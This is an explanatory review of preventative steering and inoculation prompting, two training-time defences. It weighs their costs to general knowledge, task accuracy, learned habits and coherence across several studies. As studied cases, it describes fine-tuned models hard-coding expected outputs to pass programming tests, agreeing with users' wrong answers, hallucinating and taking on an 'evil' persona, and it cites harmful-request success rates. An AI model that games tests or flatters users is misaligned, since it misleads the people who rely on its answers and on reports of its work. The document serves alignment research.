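# What preventative steering and inoculation prompting cost in capability and task performance

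## What the two methods do and what counts as a cost

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which both appeared in 2025, are techniques for training a large language model on flawed data while keeping the flaw out of the finished model. In each, the developer deliberately induces an unwanted trait during training, then stops inducing it before anyone uses the model. Researchers have tested them against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (stating invented facts), cheating on programming tests, and emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour that can appear after a model trains on a narrow harmful dataset). This protection has costs. The model may know less, do its new task worse, miss behaviour it should have learned, or give muddled answers.

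### How fine-tuning teaches more than the task

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning takes an existing model and a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the response that the model should learn to give. For each pair the training program computes a loss,

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

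which is large when the model gave the tokens of y low probability. It then shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many experiments freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on set, a LoRA adapter, but the loss is the same.

That formula does not distinguish the point of a response from its incidental features. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. In its training data, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The response praises the user, confirms the answer and then works through Euclid's algorithm. Since the user is right in every example, a model can lower its loss by learning the arithmetic or by learning to agree, and it learns to do both. The arithmetic is the target task, and the agreement is the unwanted trait, which appears later when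 a user proposes a wrong answer and the model confirms it.

Wichers and colleagues point out that fixing the data through better supervision can be expensive or infeasible. Both methods therefore leave the responses y as they are and change the conditions under which the model learns from them.

### Preventative steering

Each layer of a model adds its output to a list of numbers kept for every token, called the residual stream. Call its value at some layer h. A persona vector v is a direction in that space which corresponds to a character trait. Pushing h along v makes the model show more of that trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced both persona vectors and preventative steering. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) restate the steering procedure in full in *Inoculation Adapters* because they compare their own method against it.

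A separate language model writes 50 questions likely to draw the trait out and five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. The starting model, before fine-tuning, answers every question ten times under each instruction. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The experimenters keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 for the trait, the second scores below 50, and both are coherent. For each pair of instructions, they average h over the tokens of the kept answers on each side and subtract one average from the other. The mean of the five differences is v.

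During fine-tuning, on every pass through the model and at every token position, the program replaces

h with h + αv.

Here, α is the steering coefficient. Training changes only the weights, which adapt to a residual stream that the fixed vector v has already shifted towards the trait. At deployment, the developer removes αv, so the trained weights run on the unshifted stream.

When α = 0, the procedure is ordinary fine-tuning, as Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) note of their own experiments in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. We can therefore measure cost by raising α from zero in steps and seeing what else changes. But coefficients can't be compared directly across studies. Steering at a single layer, Tang and colleagues go up to 3, while Riché and colleagues settled on 5 after trying 1 and 5. Some experimenters instead add the vector at every layer, which makes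 the total push much larger for the same α.

Inference-time steering uses the same vector, subtracting αv as the model writes its answers, and involves no training. The subtraction continues for as long as the model is in use. Preventative steering applies no vector at deployment, so any loss of capability or task performance must come from the trained weights.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is similar to preventative steering but uses words instead of a vector. The developer rewrites each prompt x as x′ to include an explicit request for the unwanted trait, then fine-tunes on the pairs (x′, y). Two groups, Wichers et al. and Tan, Woodruff et al. (2025), tested the idea independently in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

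One of Tan and colleagues' datasets pairs school mathematics questions in English with correct solutions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. A training example then opens with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's words, which reads "You always speak in Spanish." The user asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The target response is the worked solution, in Spanish capitals, ending in 72. After training, the developer removes the system prompt. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained this way replied to ordinary requests in English, and often in capitals.

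Wichers and colleagues put the request in the user's message instead, because the system prompt reduced capabilities more in their preliminary experiments. For programming data whose solutions cheat by hard-coding the expected output, they ask for a Python function, insert the line "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and add that the code should fail on everything else. At test time they leave the line out, and in some runs they replace it with a request for a general solution. Those runs combine two interventions, so their costs and benefits can't be attributed to either one alone.

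### Why supplying the trait protects the model

Fine-tuning changes the weights only to the extent that the model's predictions differ from the training data. If a prompt or a steering vector already makes the trait likely, the model predicts the part of the target output y that displays it with little error, so training does little to build the trait into the weights. In a blog post on their work, Wichers and colleagues accordingly describe preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting that edits activations instead of text.

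Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a certain Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without an instruction to use Spanish. The loss on that word is 4.6, and training pushes up the word's score in proportion to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. Now suppose the Spanish instruction raises the probability to 0.95. The loss falls to 0.05, and the push is now proportional to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so their probability stays as low as before and training on them still changes the weights.

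Decent evidence supports this account. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt drew out the unwanted trait before any training, and compared that with how well the prompt protected against the trait after training. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, with a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, no prompt produced any cheating before training, yet several protected against it, so something else must be contributing there. One possibility is conditionalization, in which the model learns the behaviour but ties it to the training prompt, and so stops showing it when the prompt is removed.

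Both explanations also suggest where costs could come from. A prompt or vector probably affects more than the trait it targets. The model will also fail to learn other behaviors that the prompt or vector makes likely during training, and behaviors it learns to associate with the prompt or vector may disappear when that is removed.

### Four kinds of cost

A lower score on general benchmarks is the cost experimenters check for most often. They usually use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. GPQA is harder, with graduate-level science questions. These benchmarks test what the model knew before fine-tuning, so a lower score afterward means that training damaged that knowledge.

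Accuracy on the target task measures how well the model learned what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Wichers and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes the visible test and two tests the model never saw. In the arithmetic setting, they score the model's answers when the user has not proposed one. A method can protect a model by hindering all of its learning, which would lower this accuracy.

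Developers sometimes want a dataset to teach a habit, such as writing in capitals, citing academic sources or replying in French, which has no right answer to score. They want the habit to carry over to requests unlike those in training. When the same responses show both the habit and an unwanted trait, suppressing the trait may also weaken the habit. Experimenters measure this loss by asking the trained model unrelated questions and counting how often the habit appears. The loss was mild in Tan and colleagues' inoculated GPT-4.1, which often wrote in capitals after training on responses that were always capitalized.

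The last kind of cost is a loss of coherence or instruction following in the model's answers. A judge model rates coherence, and the IFEval benchmark measures instruction following. Coherence also affects the measurement of safety. Tan and colleagues discard answers with a coherence score below 30 before they compute the rate of misaligned answers, and Riché and colleagues discard those scoring 50 or below. A method that turned half of a model's answers into gibberish could therefore appear safe unless coherence was reported separately. Riché and colleagues prefer to report the average coherence score rather than the share of answers above a cut-off, because a cut-off hides small losses.

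These four quantities can change independently because they depend on different things. Answering a multiple-choice anatomy question takes knowledge from the original training and a single letter of output, so that ability may survive changes that ruin a page of prose. Such a question also doesn't test whether the model learned a new fact or habit from fine-tuning. Riché and colleagues mention the extreme case of a fine-tuning run with the learning rate set to zero. The weights never change, so the unwanted trait is absent and MMLU and coherence are unchanged, but the model has learned none of its task.

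In experiments, one measure can change while another holds steady. When Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation prompts to clean data, which had no unwanted trait to suppress, they found no significant loss in task performance. But instruction following, measured by IFEval, declined in the model trained on Reddit replies, though not in the one trained on code. Tang and colleagues found a larger difference when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on data that induces hallucination and steered with the matching vector. As the steering coefficient rose from 0 to 3, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 91.2% to 6.3%, while MMLU stayed between 74.7% and 76.2% and coherence barely changed. This was an improvement, but it shows that a model's behavior can change greatly with little effect on its MMLU score, so a paper that reports MMLU alone covers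 one of the four costs.

### Three reference points

A cost is a difference between the protected model and another model, so its size depends on which model is used for comparison. The protected model can be compared with the starting model, with the unprotected fine-tune, or with the clean-data fine-tune. The unprotected fine-tune is the starting model trained on the same data with neither method. The clean-data fine-tune is trained on a version of the data with the unwanted trait removed.

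In a forum comment, Runjin Chen responded to a reader's suggestion that steering might do more harm on normal data than on bad data. Chen had fine-tuned a model on medical questions with correct answers, and its MMLU score fell from 72.4 to 68.8. With the "evil" persona vector added during training at a coefficient of 3.0, enough to remove the evil trait completely when the data contained medical errors, the score was 72.3. The steered model therefore scored 3.5 points higher than the unsteered fine-tune and 0.1 points lower than the starting model. Either comparison alone would be misleading, because fine-tuning by itself lowered the score by 3.6 points and steering prevented nearly all of that loss.

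The target task gives some reason to doubt that the steered model simply learned less, since the rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% both with and without steering. Chen called the experiments preliminary, and they are, because they cover only one dataset and one trait at one steering strength. Small differences may also be due to sampling error. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of steering vectors in general, scored its models on 30 questions from each MMLU subject, or 1,710 in total. At the accuracy of about 46% found there, chance alone gives a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but a difference of 0.1 points is still negligible.

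Because the medical answers in Chen's example were correct to begin with, the unprotected fine-tune is also the clean-data fine-tune. With flawed data, these are two different models, and the choice of which to compare against can determine whether a method appears to reduce performance. A model that has learned to cheat on programming tests writes few correct programs, so an inoculated model can easily outperform it and still do worse than one trained on honest solutions. A developer who is stuck with flawed data can decide whether to use the method by comparing it with the unprotected fine-tune. Finding out whether paying to clean the data would have been better requires a comparison with the clean-data fine-tune.

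Riché and colleagues build the reference points into their scoring. They measure how much of a wanted trait survives as

(W − W_start) / (W_clean − W_start),

where W is how strongly the protected model shows the trait and the other two terms are the same measurement for the starting model and the clean-data fine-tune. If those two score 0.1 and 0.9 and the protected model scores 0.7, it has kept 75% of what clean data would have taught. For the unwanted trait the unprotected fine-tune takes the place of the clean one, so that 1 means no protection. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1.

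The clean-data fine-tune is the hardest of the three to obtain, because the methods are meant for cases where clean data is hard to get. Riché and colleagues call theirs "oracle-like". For one dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, they had GPT-4.1 write a second, harmless set of answers. They could do this because they knew exactly what was wrong with the first set.

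## Preventative steering at increasing strength: effects on MMLU, learned facts and coherence

Researchers have trained open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters at a series of steering coefficients to measure the side effects of stronger steering. General knowledge hardly changed wherever they measured it. Steering did more damage to the facts and habits taught by the training data, and in the most detailed sweep the damage grew quickly once the coefficient was high enough to suppress the trait well.

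### Learning new facts

In September 2025, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi tested whether preventative steering interferes with learning facts. They expected that teaching a model new facts would also make it hallucinate more. A true statement about an event after the model's training data ends looks much like an invented one, because the model has no basis for either. Training on many such statements could teach the model each fact, or it could make the model more willing to state things it doesn't know.

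Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and turned each into 20 differently worded question-and-answer conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these conversations, adding the hallucination vector at every layer. To check whether the model had learned a fact, they asked about it in a new wording, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the answer was right. GPT-4.1-mini also scored hallucination from 0 to 100, using ten answers to each of 20 other questions. They tested general knowledge with MMLU.

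Before training, the model answered about 6% of the fact questions correctly, since some later events can be guessed from earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 93% and made the model hallucinate more. With preventative steering at a coefficient of 1.25, the hallucination score was about 20, the same as before training, and the model answered 79% of the fact questions correctly. Inference-time steering needed a coefficient of 2.0 to reduce hallucination as far, and accuracy then fell to 37%.

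Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore gained 87 points. Preventative steering kept 73 of them (about 84%), while inference-time steering kept 31 (about 36%). The comparison is fair because both methods had removed the same amount of hallucination.

Preventative steering lowered accuracy on the learned facts by 14 points, which is too large a drop to be explained by the choice of questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.5 points, although that leaves out variation between training runs. MMLU accuracy stayed level at every coefficient tested. A developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the protection did no harm, when the model had failed to learn about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have learned.

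It isn't clear whether the model failed to learn those facts or learned them but didn't state them. During training, the vector made the model more likely to state unfamiliar things. Once the vector was removed, the model may have answered "I don't know" even when its weights contained the answer. The accuracy score can't separate the two cases because it counts both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as failures. A multiple-choice version of the questions might separate them. The difference matters because a better prompt could recover facts that the model learned but didn't state.

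The facts were also true, so there were no errors in the dataset to remove. A developer in this position can accept the extra hallucination, lose 14 points of accuracy with preventative steering, or lose 56 with inference-time steering.

### Why steering at inference time costs more

Steering at inference time, as the model writes, also lowered MMLU substantially in Chen and Arditi's experiment. Bas and Novak (2025) found similar damage in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, where they added vectors for 50 behaviours to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, at coefficients from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily as the coefficient rose, nearly to zero at the top of the range. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100, against about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in a prompt instead. That average probably overstates what a careful user would lose, because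 it includes coefficients far beyond the useful range. Bas and Novak also added traits, whereas a defender steering at inference time would subtract them.

Steering also lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tests feature steering, which adjusts a model's internal features during generation but doesn't use persona vectors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.2% with a plain prompt for the desired behaviour and 46.3% with feature steering. The 70-billion-parameter version lost 13.5 points.

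In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) call the loss of coherence a major obstacle to using steering in practice. They suspect that the residual stream is the wrong place to intervene. It holds the combined output of many parts of the model, so steering meant for one trait also disturbs other features. They propose intervening instead on three attention heads (small components that move information between tokens).

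Preventative steering changes the same residual stream as inference-time steering, but the weights can adjust to the change during training. This is a plausible reason why it reduces capability less, and it fits Chen and Arditi's results.

Inference-time steering doesn't always make a model incoherent, however. Tang and colleagues used it to reduce sycophancy and hallucination to below 6% on three models, and coherence stayed above 89% in five of the six cases. For hallucination on Llama, the sixth case, coherence fell to 40% at a coefficient of 3. But they steered models that hadn't been fine-tuned to show the traits, and which showed them only 4% to 34% of the time. Removing a trait that fine-tuning has raised to 90% or more is harder, so these figures can't be compared with their results for preventative steering.

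### Steering when the data is harmless

A developer might want to steer as a precaution when they don't know whether a dataset will teach an unwanted trait. Chen and Arditi therefore repeated their sweep on two harmless datasets. One contained medical questions with correct answers. The other contained answers the model had written itself, so that training on them would not shift what it tended to say. They again steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every layer, using vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

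Steering had a negligible effect on MMLU scores in the sweep. In Chen's separate run on correct medical answers, it even prevented most of the small loss that fine-tuning caused. But MMLU was the sweep's only test of capability, and the fact experiment had shown that a sizeable loss can fail to show up in MMLU scores.

The steering did lower the model's sycophancy and hallucination scores from their ordinary, non-zero levels to about zero, even though neither dataset raised those scores without steering. So the vector affects the trained weights even when there is nothing to prevent. A reduction in sycophancy is welcome, but removing a trait that is useful in moderation would make the model worse in a way that a benchmark of general knowledge is unlikely to detect.

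### MMLU and coherence on three models

Tang and colleagues ran the widest check on MMLU. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on data that induces sycophancy and, separately, on data that induces hallucination. They trained each of the six combinations of model and data at 13 steering coefficients, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, and added the vector at a single layer.

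MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any of these sweeps. Scores on the smaller Qwen model ranged from 69.6% to 70.3%. Llama's ranged from 58.0% to 62.9%, but that range pools two sweeps on different training data. Since neither sweep spans more than 2.1 points, their midpoints must be at least 2.8 points apart, so the choice of training data affected Llama's MMLU score more than steering did. Coherence was flat or rose slightly in every sweep.

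The results are encouraging, but most of the unwanted trait remained. At a steering coefficient of zero, the fine-tuned models showed the trait 89% to 100% of the time. The table shows how much remained at a coefficient of 3, the strongest setting.

| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.4% | 70.0% |

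Only sycophancy on Llama fell by more than half. A method that leaves 94.6% of a trait in place has barely worked, so we should expect it to do little harm to capability. To measure how much protection reduces capability, we need to compare methods or settings that remove the same share of the trait, as Chen and Arditi did when they brought hallucination back to its original level. Tang and colleagues did not test steering strong enough for that comparison. Their sweeps show that weak steering at one layer does little harm to MMLU scores or coherence, but not what happens at strengths that would remove the trait.

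The steering also affected safety. The hallucination vector reduced the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test by 39 points on Llama and 68 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two smaller models, and also reduced it on the larger Qwen. The sycophancy vector had smaller and mixed effects on safety, and the success rate on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

Each result in these sweeps comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so a difference of a point or two between neighbouring coefficients may be noise. They also chose the layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up the choice from the smaller Qwen, without testing alternatives. A different layer might give more suppression at the same coefficient.

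### Why a coefficient means different things in different experiments

Chen and Arditi's steering strength of 1.25 cannot be compared directly with Tang and colleagues' 3. Each layer of a model passes its residual stream to the next, so a vector added at layer 5 is still largely present at layer 20. When experimenters add a vector at every layer, the additions accumulate.

Suppose a model has 28 layers that all use the same vector v and don't otherwise alter the stream. Steering at one layer with α = 1.25 shifts the final stream by 1.25v, while steering at every layer shifts it by 28 × 1.25v, or 35v. Real layers have different vectors and respond to their inputs, so no fixed multiplier converts between single-layer and all-layer steering. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about their own all-layer test in *Shifting the Gradient*. Their vectors already estimated the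 total shift at each layer, so adding the full shift again at every layer could compound it.

The results for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ accordingly. In the fact experiment, steering at every layer with a coefficient of 1.25 returned the score to its original level. At one layer, the same coefficient left hallucination above 96% on all of Tang and colleagues' models. Grant and colleagues raised the coefficient to 9 at one layer and lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Part of this gap must come from the data, because training on true facts encourages hallucination far less than training on a dataset chosen for its fabricated content, so it is impossible to say how much is due to the number of layers.

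The same steering coefficient can be strong in one model and weak in another, even if both have the same number of layers, because a steering vector has more effect where the ordinary activations are small. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy at inference time, therefore uses coefficients up to 5,000 for Google's Gemma but only up to 500 for Qwen. The coefficient of 5 at which Riché and colleagues compare preventative steering with other defences doesn't by itself show how strong the steering is. The amount of trait removed is a better measure.

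### How the cost grows with the coefficient

Grant and colleagues tested steering strengths whose effect ranged from weak to almost complete suppression of an "evil" persona, while tracking a harmless trait that the model ought to learn. They took a dataset of malicious answers that teaches Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the persona and put every answer in capital letters. An ideal defence would block the malice while letting the model learn the capitals. They steered with the evil vector at layer 20. After training, a judge model scored answers for evil and coherence, and a program calculated the share of letters in upper case.

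| Steering coefficient | Evil score | Letters in capitals | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% | 79.8 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 79.1 |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% | 78.7 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 82.6 |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% | 85.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% | 86.8 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% | 90.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% | 89.3 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 lowered the evil score by 32 points and the share of capitals by only 2, or about 0.06 points of capitals lost for each point of evil removed. That ratio rose to about 1.35 between strengths 1 and 2, and to about 3.3 between 2 and 3. By then there were few capitals left to lose, since ordinary English prose contains a few per cent anyway. On this dataset, a developer could keep most of the style while removing roughly half the evil, but could not keep it with nearly complete protection.

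Coherence scores are misleading here. They dipped slightly at first, then rose to their best values at strengths 6 and 9, where the model had learned almost nothing from the data. The unprotected fine-tune, which rants in capitals, scored only 80.3, so a model that fails to learn the ranting can score higher. When the same group trained on the malicious answers in normal capitalization, the unprotected model scored 91.0, and steering at strength 2 lowered that to 86.2. A flat or rising coherence score, such as Tang and colleagues found, may therefore reflect a small loss from steering offset by a gain from removing the trait.

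The loss also varies a lot between models, even when steering cuts the evil score to a similar level, between 42 and 49. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed a coefficient of 1.5 to reach that range and scored 80.5% on capitals. Qwen3-4B, a smaller and newer model, needed a coefficient of 2 and scored 98%, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 6 and scored 97%. Most of these experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their losses may be worse than usual.

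How well steering blocks an unwanted trait while preserving a harmless one also depends on the traits. When Grant and colleagues treated capital letters as the unwanted trait and Spanish as the harmless one, a coefficient of 1 blocked the capitals almost entirely, while the Spanish score stayed at 95.1. When hallucination was the unwanted trait and capitals were the harmless one, a coefficient of 9 reduced the share of capitals from 99% to 65% but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.8 to 96.0.

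These figures are limited by the large steps between coefficients (3, 6, 9) and by standard errors that cover variation between answers but not between training runs. Writing in capital letters is also unusually simple to learn, so a useful skill might not disappear at the same coefficient. Grant and colleagues did not run MMLU, so we can't tell from their sweep whether general knowledge survives the strengths that removed the capitals. The best evidence on that is still Chen and Arditi's finding that MMLU held up at full suppression on one model.

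### What happens when the push is too strong

If the vector protects a model by making the flawed data easier to predict, it should lower the loss on that data. Grant and colleagues checked this on the malicious answers before any training. The loss was 3.703 per token without steering and was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75. At a coefficient of 2, where steering protected much better, the loss was 3.968, higher than without steering. So easier prediction can explain the protection only when steering is weak.

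Their explanation starts from the slope of the loss. Steering replaces h with h + αv at every token, so by the chain rule

dL/dα = Σₜ ⟨∂L/∂hₜ, v⟩,

where hₜ is the residual stream at token t. When the sum is negative, a further push towards the trait would lower the loss, so training still tends to build the trait into the weights. The sum is zero where the loss is lowest. Beyond that point it is positive, because the vector now supplies more of the trait than the data contains, and training lowers the loss by pushing the weights in the opposite direction. When the developer removes the vector, that opposite push remains.

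Measurements of the trained models support this. With the vector removed, the activations of the model steered at strength 2 were 7.0 units further from the evil direction than the starting model's, while the model fine-tuned without steering had moved 5.7 units towards it. In another test, training on data written in an optimistic tone raised the model's optimism score from 77.7 to 88.7, but with steering the score ended at 67.5, below where it started. The same overshoot would explain why sycophancy and hallucination fell to zero when Chen and Arditi trained on harmless data.

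This is only part of what steering does. In runs of one pass through the data, Grant and colleagues deleted the component of the training signal along the evil vector. Steering still protected the model, but less well. The evil score was 43.2 with the deletion, compared with 23.6 under ordinary steering and 90.0 with no defence. They haven't established how the vector alters learning in other directions, so the overshoot doesn't by itself explain why the capital letters were lost.

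The opposite push levels off at moderate strengths. Grant and colleagues tracked the activations' position along the evil vector during training, again with the vector removed. At a coefficient of 2, it moved from −22.8 to −30.2 and stayed there. It fell to −862.0 at a coefficient of 100 and to −982.0 at 500. They interpret this to mean that the weights can offset a limited push and still fit the data, but offsetting a huge one takes the activations far outside the range in which the model can write.

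Coherence was 0.0 at every coefficient tested from 100 to 5,000. When asked how it handles conflicts between groups of people, the model trained at 100 produced a string of programming terms and word fragments, with "setBackgroundColor" repeated many times. The evil score never exceeded 0.3 at these strengths, so the defence would look successful if judged by that score alone.

Smaller losses appear at coefficients well below those that caused the collapse. On Llama-3.1-8B, coherence fell from 90.6 without steering to 85.7 at a coefficient of 6 and 78.6 at 9, where the evil score was still 23.1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that collapsed, still gave coherent answers at 9. Its coherence must break down somewhere between 9 and 100, but Grant and colleagues report no training runs in that range. The runs at 100 and above also used an earlier version of the evil vector, which makes the range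 harder to narrow.

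## Inoculation prompts in supervised fine-tuning: effects on task accuracy and benchmarks

A developer using an inoculation prompt chooses its wording and placement, but has no coefficient to vary. Researchers therefore measure its effect on capability by comparing models trained with different prompts or with none. In most of these experiments, the losses were small. Accuracy on the target task often rose, because the unwanted trait had been causing wrong answers, and scores on knowledge benchmarks hardly changed. Instruction following declined more.

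### Four training tasks

Wichers and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of task accuracy. They fine-tuned small open models on four datasets that each mix a useful behavior with an unwanted trait, then scored the models on the useful behavior with the inoculation prompt removed. Most of their results average at least five training runs. The table compares the inoculated models with models fine-tuned without inoculation.

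| Training data | Model | Target-task score | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions that hard-code the tested value | Qwen-2-7B base | Programs that pass all three tests | Higher |
| Restaurant reviews with a misleading cue | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Correct ratings when the cue is reversed | Much higher |
| Divisor problems in which the user is always right | Gemma 2B Instruct | Correct answers when the user proposes none | Slightly lower with most prompts |
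| Toxic but persuasive Reddit replies | Qwen-2-7B base | Persuasiveness from 0 to 10 | Slightly higher |

### Why correct programs increased without correct examples

The programming data comes from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a collection of short exercises. Each training prompt describes an exercise and shows one test. A script wrote each training response as a function that always returns the value the test expects. For example, if an exercise asks for the square of a number and the test checks that square(3) equals 9, the response is a function called "square" that returns 9 for every input.

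Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B only on incorrect programs that pass the visible test. The inoculated model wrote more correct programs, and fewer that passed only the visible test, than the model fine-tuned without inoculation. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it also outperformed the starting model, even though the fine-tuning data contained no correct solutions.

Their explanation is that a hack still contains a lot worth learning. The starting model was a base model, which continues text but hasn't learned to carry out requests. The training responses contain only valid Python code. In the example above, everything except the 9 would also appear in a good answer. A model that learns the format without the hard-coding can then use programming knowledge it already had.

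This result doesn't show whether inoculation lets a model learn a new skill, because the hacks contained no programming skill to learn. Instead, the model got better at using skills from its original training. Mixtral Instruct already followed instructions, so it had less to learn from the format. Its rate of correct solutions rose only slightly above the starting model's, but it did so with every inoculation prompt the researchers tried. The error bars for Mixtral cover variation between test problems but not between training runs, so the slight rise could be luck.

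A mixed dataset is a better test of learning. When half the training solutions were correct and half were hacks, Qwen outperformed the starting model after training with each of the inoculation prompts.

All of these runs lasted only about 50 to 200 training steps. In preliminary experiments on the programming and Reddit data, longer training weakened the protection. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation in their blog post and suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. A developer who needs several passes through the data to teach a difficult skill may therefore have to give up some protection.

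### A misleading cue in restaurant reviews

In the sentiment task, the model reads a restaurant review and rates it from 0 to 4. Each review comes with tags for the topics it mentions, such as food or ambience. Wichers and colleagues selected the training data so that every review mentioning ambience had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. A model can do well on this data by reading the tag and ignoring the review. The test data reverses the pattern, so that shortcut gives wrong answers.

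Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned with inoculation prompts stating that reviews about ambience have higher ratings. Over at least ten training runs, the inoculated models were much more accurate than both the starting model and the model fine-tuned without inoculation. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading link between ambience and ratings.

Some accuracy was still missing, perhaps because the model kept using the tag a little or because it learned less about judging sentiment. Only the second would be a cost of inoculation, but both would lower the same score. The task is good evidence that inoculation helps when the data contains a false shortcut, but it can't show that the model fully learned the underlying skill.

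When the researchers used a test-time prompt with an instruction to rely on the cue, the inoculated model was less accurate than the model trained without inoculation. A user who happened to mention the cue could therefore bring some of the errors back.

### Small losses on divisor problems

The greatest-common-divisor task separates math skill from sycophancy more cleanly. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on 1,000 problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the response agrees. They measured sycophancy on problems where the user proposes a wrong answer, and accuracy on problems where the user proposes none.

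Most inoculation prompts that stated the user was right, or told the model to act as if the user were right, reduced sycophancy. Most of these also slightly lowered accuracy on divisor problems. They raised accuracy on modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division), a related task that was not in the training data.

Wichers and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but the training examples suggest a reason for the loss. The working in each example ends with the number the user proposed. A prompt saying that the user is correct may therefore lead the model to rely more on copying that number and learn less from the calculation. Copying doesn't help at test time, when the user proposes no number.

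The gain on remainders could come from weaker generalisation. Training a small model on a thousand similar problems might encourage it to treat other arithmetic questions as divisor problems. If some of that habit depends on the inoculation prompt, it would weaken when the prompt is removed. The model would then be slightly less accurate on divisor problems and make fewer mistakes on remainders. This explanation fails if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't push accuracy on remainders below the starting model's, because there would be no damage for inoculation to prevent.

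### Persuasive replies and an unreliable score

The Reddit data comes from Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 replies they chose for being both persuasive and toxic. A Claude Sonnet model rated persuasiveness, and OpenAI's moderation system scored harassment from 0 to 1. The training replies averaged 5.82 for persuasiveness and 0.362 for harassment.

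Four of the five inoculation prompts, such as a request for a "very mean and disrespectful response", reduced harassment and slightly raised the replies' persuasiveness scores. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the judge may rate replies as more persuasive because they are polite. If so, the score would rise as toxicity fell even if the arguments were no better, and it could hide a small loss in their quality.

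Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, reused this task with models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Persuasiveness collapsed after every kind of fine-tuning they tried, with or without inoculation, and they dropped it as a measure of the wanted trait. The Reddit replies were poor training data for these models, so the task couldn't show whether inoculation preserves a skill.

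### How wording and placement affect the cost

A developer can lose accuracy by choosing the wrong inoculation prompt. On the divisor problems, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues conclude that the method can be brittle. Testing prompts on the starting model doesn't always identify the ineffective ones, because some prompts that produced similar amounts of sycophancy before training differed greatly in how well they protected against it afterwards.

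Models trained with prompts to praise the user gave less praise afterwards but still agreed with users' wrong answers. Every training response contained both praise and agreement, but the prompts reduced only the praise. A developer who misidentifies the unwanted trait can therefore suppress a harmless one and leave the real problem in place.

On the sentiment task, the prompt's wording affected accuracy. Stating the pattern as a fact worked better than ordering the model to follow it. Mentioning that ambience was one of the review's categories also helped, but specifying the exact ratings made the results slightly worse. On the programming task, the model performed no better after training with two of the four prompts than it had before training.

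Instructions on unrelated subjects, such as a ban on writing C# code, worked much less well than instructions that asked for the unwanted trait. This suggests that the benefit depends on the instruction's content, and not only on the change of prompt between training and testing that inoculation always involves.

The placement of the instruction can also affect capability. Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message because instructions in the system message had reduced capabilities more, but they don't explain why. A system message opens every training conversation in the same way, so the model may learn to associate its whole way of answering, including the useful parts, with that opening. An instruction inside a user's request takes up a smaller part of an input that varies between examples.

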